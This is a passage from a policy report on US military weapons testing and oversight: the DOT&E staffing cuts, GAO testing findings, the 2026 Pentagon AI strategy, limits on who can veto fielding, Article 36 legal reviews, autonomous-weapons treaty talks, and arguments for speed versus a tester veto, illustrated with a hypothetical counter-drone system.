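Hegseth's May 2025 order cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30, removed all but one of its senior executives and ended contractor support within seven days. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts, the latest figure in the published accounts. The number of programmes on its full oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years.

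The list shrank by about a third, and not only because of staff cuts. Some programmes had finished testing, others merged or were cancelled, and in some cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. But civilian posts fell by nearly two-thirds, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to almost four. Counting the lost contractors would make that increase larger.

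The cuts also affected the office's expertise. It closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. Staff told GAO that they were overseeing weapons outside their fields and lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Hedgerow depends on a radar and a radio link, so a reviewer without that expertise could easily accept a weak test.

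GAO warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case of this happening. That offers only slight reassurance, because DOT&E is less likely to find such a case with fewer staff. Congress had asked DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation affected its testing within 60 days of a 2026 budget law, but DOT&E had not done so by May.

### Testers who arrive late

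GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compares the Pentagon's policies with four practices GAO saw at leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, collect users' opinions throughout, and give testers digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular product.

The Pentagon's policies partly matched these practices for software and for urgent purchases, but mostly did not for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. GAO read the planning documents of eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that any had used the practices. It made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

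The comparison does not show that the tests themselves were poor, because GAO reviewed policies and plans, and chose the four practices because they help companies deliver complex products quickly. Its most useful finding for the argument over speed is that tests, which programmes often blame for delays, tend to reveal problems that already existed because the programme started from unrealistic assumptions.

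Some of the delay comes from how testers work. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that, in the past, testers did not usually share their findings until the final report was signed. If Hedgerow's testers found the winter fault in the first week of a three-month trial and followed that custom, the developers would spend three months building on a classifier they would then have to retrain.

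A month before the study came out, Hegseth ordered the department to "reduce test oversight", streamline its testing requirements and modernise its test facilities. GAO had already finished its analysis and did not assess the order's effects.

### Orders to move faster

Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy as a memorandum in January 2026. It calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines for development and directs the department to measure what new AI contributes to its missions. According to GAO, the strategy also "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Such policies usually come from the companies that supply the models. The term Responsible AI had referred to the department's checks on AI, and it now also covers removing suppliers' limits on how the department uses their models.

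The strategy did not repeal the tenets, but it required the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy's directions. Hegseth gave his reasoning in a speech that month, quoted by NPR, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. The revised text was apparently still not public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the text privately, but in either case the public cannot tell what has changed.

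The effect of a revision would depend on what it changed. If it only removed signatures from the senior review, Hedgerow's checks would stay the same, because Hedgerow is exempt from that review. If it dropped the requirement for realistic testing or for an operator who can stop the weapon in time, it would remove the basis for most of the evidence described in earlier sections. Senator Gallego's letter to Hegseth in June asked about the second kind of change.

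The department is creating a new command to field such weapons, with a mission to "rapidly build" uncrewed ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order of 30 November under which the command is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of an armed service, and according to the order, he can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not legislate. The deadlines Vincent reports cover robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing or legal review. The memo is only one page long and may leave those for later, but someone will still have to decide who tests the command's weapons.

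Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote on 21 September that recent events had given them "growing concern" that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of governance, Military Times reports. Reed has also called on Congress to set clearer limits. The senators' letter does not bind the agencies, and a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, so Congress would have to put a requirement in a statute to make it last. The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would begin to do this.

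### Who can refuse?

Very few of the people who check an American weapon can stop it from entering service:

| Who | Strongest step available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI council | Share advice | Has no charter |
| GAO | Make recommendations | The department may decline them |
| DOT&E | Reject a major programme's plan for operational tests, and report bad results to Congress | Cannot forbid fielding |
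| Reviewing lawyer | Find the weapon unlawful | Cannot attach conditions alone |
| Officials in the senior review | Withhold approval | Many weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review |
| Congress | Refuse money or change the law | Usually acts once a year, and on large programmes |

Under American law, a major programme cannot move to full production until it has completed operational tests and DOT&E has reported on them. But the weapon does not have to pass the tests, and a service can field early copies before these conditions are met, as the Army planned to do with the Dark Eagle missile. A project as small as Hedgerow would probably not count as a major programme.

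Bad test results have still ended purchases when someone with authority acted on them. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after tests showed that it added little to the Army's existing defences. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. In the 2023 budget, Congress refused a request for $400 million to buy more of the combat goggles that had made soldiers ill in trials. In both cases the testers could stop the purchase only by convincing people above them, which they can do only if they have examined the system and those people read the results.

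### Reviews in other countries

Much less is known outside the United States. A 2019 count found fewer than 20 states known to carry out legal reviews of weapons, and there seems to be no newer count. Article 36 binds more than 170 states, and no more than about one in ten of those states is known to comply, because the states known to carry out reviews include the United States and Israel, which are not bound by it.

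The true share could be higher, because the treaty does not require states to publish their reviews or report them to anyone, and a government may ask a military lawyer about each new rifle without having a formal procedure. Many parties also buy few weapons, often of old designs. But a state that buys a system like Hedgerow from abroad has the same duty to review it as the state that built it, and a lawyer with no engineers and no test data could do little more than read the seller's description. Australia hosts meetings for reviewers, but these are unlikely to reach governments that have no reviewers.

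Nobody enforces the duty. A state that skips a review faces no inspection, and another state could object only if it knew.

### Talks on a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. They still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies were using them widely.

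In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026 apparently did not produce a ban, since the International Committee of the Red Cross was still calling for one that December.

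### The case for speed

People who want faster approvals point to the risk of delay, which testers do not usually have to answer for. There will be an inquiry if Hedgerow shoots down a light aircraft, but nobody may ever blame the delay if drones kill soldiers at a base still waiting for the system. Hegseth openly accepted this trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

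The Pentagon's record supports the complaint about slowness. GAO found in June 2025 that the average expected time for a major programme to deliver a first usable version was about 12 years, up from 10 years in 2019. An enemy may change its drones many times in that period, so a thoroughly tested defence can be obsolete when it arrives. Some evidence, such as how a crew behaves after months of quiet, also comes only from a system in service.

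How much a delay costs depends on the threat. Suppose a check holds Hedgerow back for 2 months at a base that 25 drones attack each month, and that the crew stops 20 more drones in every 100 with the system than without it. (These figures are invented.) The delay then lets through

2 × 25 × 0.2 = 10

extra drones. If the check has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a serious fault that everyone else would have missed, the wait is worthwhile only if the fault would do more harm than 100 drones getting through, because 10 / 0.1 = 100. At a base that sees one drone a month, the figure falls from 100 to 4. The argument for a quick approval is therefore strong at a base under attack and weak at a quiet one, and a deadline that applies to both will be wrong for at least one of them.

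The calculation treats all harm alike, but the extra drones would mostly hit soldiers, while a wrong launch could kill a civilian pilot who never agreed to the risk. It also assumes that checking must cause delay. If testers work alongside the developers from the start, as GAO recommends, they do much of the checking during development.

### The case for a veto

Supporters of a veto answer that advice is overridden when it threatens a delivery date. A project office wants its system to succeed, and the officers above it have usually promised to deliver it. In GAO's survey, four offices had requirements that did not follow guidance the department had endorsed for four years, and no one had stopped them. Testers who cannot block a weapon can still embarrass the people who field it, but the Pentagon has made that harder by withdrawing test reports from the public.

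A military can still function when its legal reviews are binding. New Zealand's legal reviewer makes the final decision on whether a weapon is lawful, although New Zealand buys far fewer weapons than the United States.

But whoever holds a veto has a reason to overuse it, just as a project office has a reason to be less cautious than it should be. The tester would take the blame for an accident and almost none for a delay. Testers also know less than a commander about how urgently a base needs protection. A strict approval requirement also gives the services more reason to choose a route that avoids it, as DOT&E's staff fear they already do.

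A narrower power would avoid most of these problems. The independent tester could block one mode of use, such as Hedgerow's automatic mode, while the base used the rest of the system. The defence secretary could overrule the block, but only in writing, for a fixed period and with a copy to the committees in Congress. The decision would stay with someone who answers for both the war and the accident, and the objection would be hard to ignore quietly. DOT&E would also need more staff, because it would have to examine a system before it could block any use of it.

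### The case for a treaty

Campaigners for a treaty can accept the whole argument for a veto and still consider a veto inadequate. Even an independent national check applies a government's own standard to its own weapons. The law sets no error rate, and states disagree about how much human control it requires, so two careful reviewers could approve quite different weapons. Most governments are not known to have a reviewer. National policy can also change quickly, as shown by the order to rewrite the American directive in 90 days.

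Reviewers also examine weapons one at a time. A lawyer assessing Hedgerow would not consider whether its mistaken launch could set off an automatic defence system across a tense border, or the reverse. Governments would have to work together to deal with that danger.

The main doubt about a treaty is whether it would bind the states that matter. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. The use of autonomy is also harder to verify than the presence of mines. Because automatic mode is only a setting, an inspector could look over Hedgerow's launcher and radar without learning whether its crew uses that mode.

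States would still need national checks under a treaty. If they agreed to allow autonomous weapons only against equipment and only under effective supervision, someone would still have to run drills to find out whether Hedgerow's operator can stop it. A treaty could give all testers a common question to answer, which they now lack.

### Evidence that could separate them

The dispute about speed depends partly on how many days each programme spends waiting for testers and lawyers, compared with money, contracts or redesign. The Pentagon could collect these figures from its own files. Weakening tests and reviews would save very little if they account for 5 per cent of the time, but Hegseth's case is much stronger if they account for half.

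To judge independent oversight, researchers could compare how often serious faults appear after fielding in fast-track programmes with and without DOT&E's involvement. The comparison would be unfair if the office had picked the riskiest programmes, so researchers should compare similar weapons, or the office should choose at random which of them to oversee. The small number of programmes is also a problem. If serious faults appeared in about 10 per cent of the 15 programmes under oversight and 30 per cent of the other 95, researchers still could not confidently rule out chance. They would need several years of data and would have to look equally hard for faults in both groups.

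A comparison of that kind could show that oversight finds faults, but not that testers need a veto. To judge whether they do, researchers would need the cases in which testers objected and a service fielded the weapon anyway. Advice may be enough if the services usually repaired the fault before fielding the weapon, but the case for a veto would be strong if the faults testers warned about later injured people.

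The claim that national reviews cannot provide a common standard is easier to test. At the Australian-hosted meetings, reviewers from ten countries could each write a finding on the same fictional system, using the same trial results and without consulting the others. If nine of the ten barred automatic mode in snow and near an open airstrip, national reviews would be more consistent than campaigners fear. If the answers ranged from full approval to prohibition, governments would have evidence that existing law leaves too much open to interpretation. Neither result would apply to the 150 or so states that have no known reviewers.
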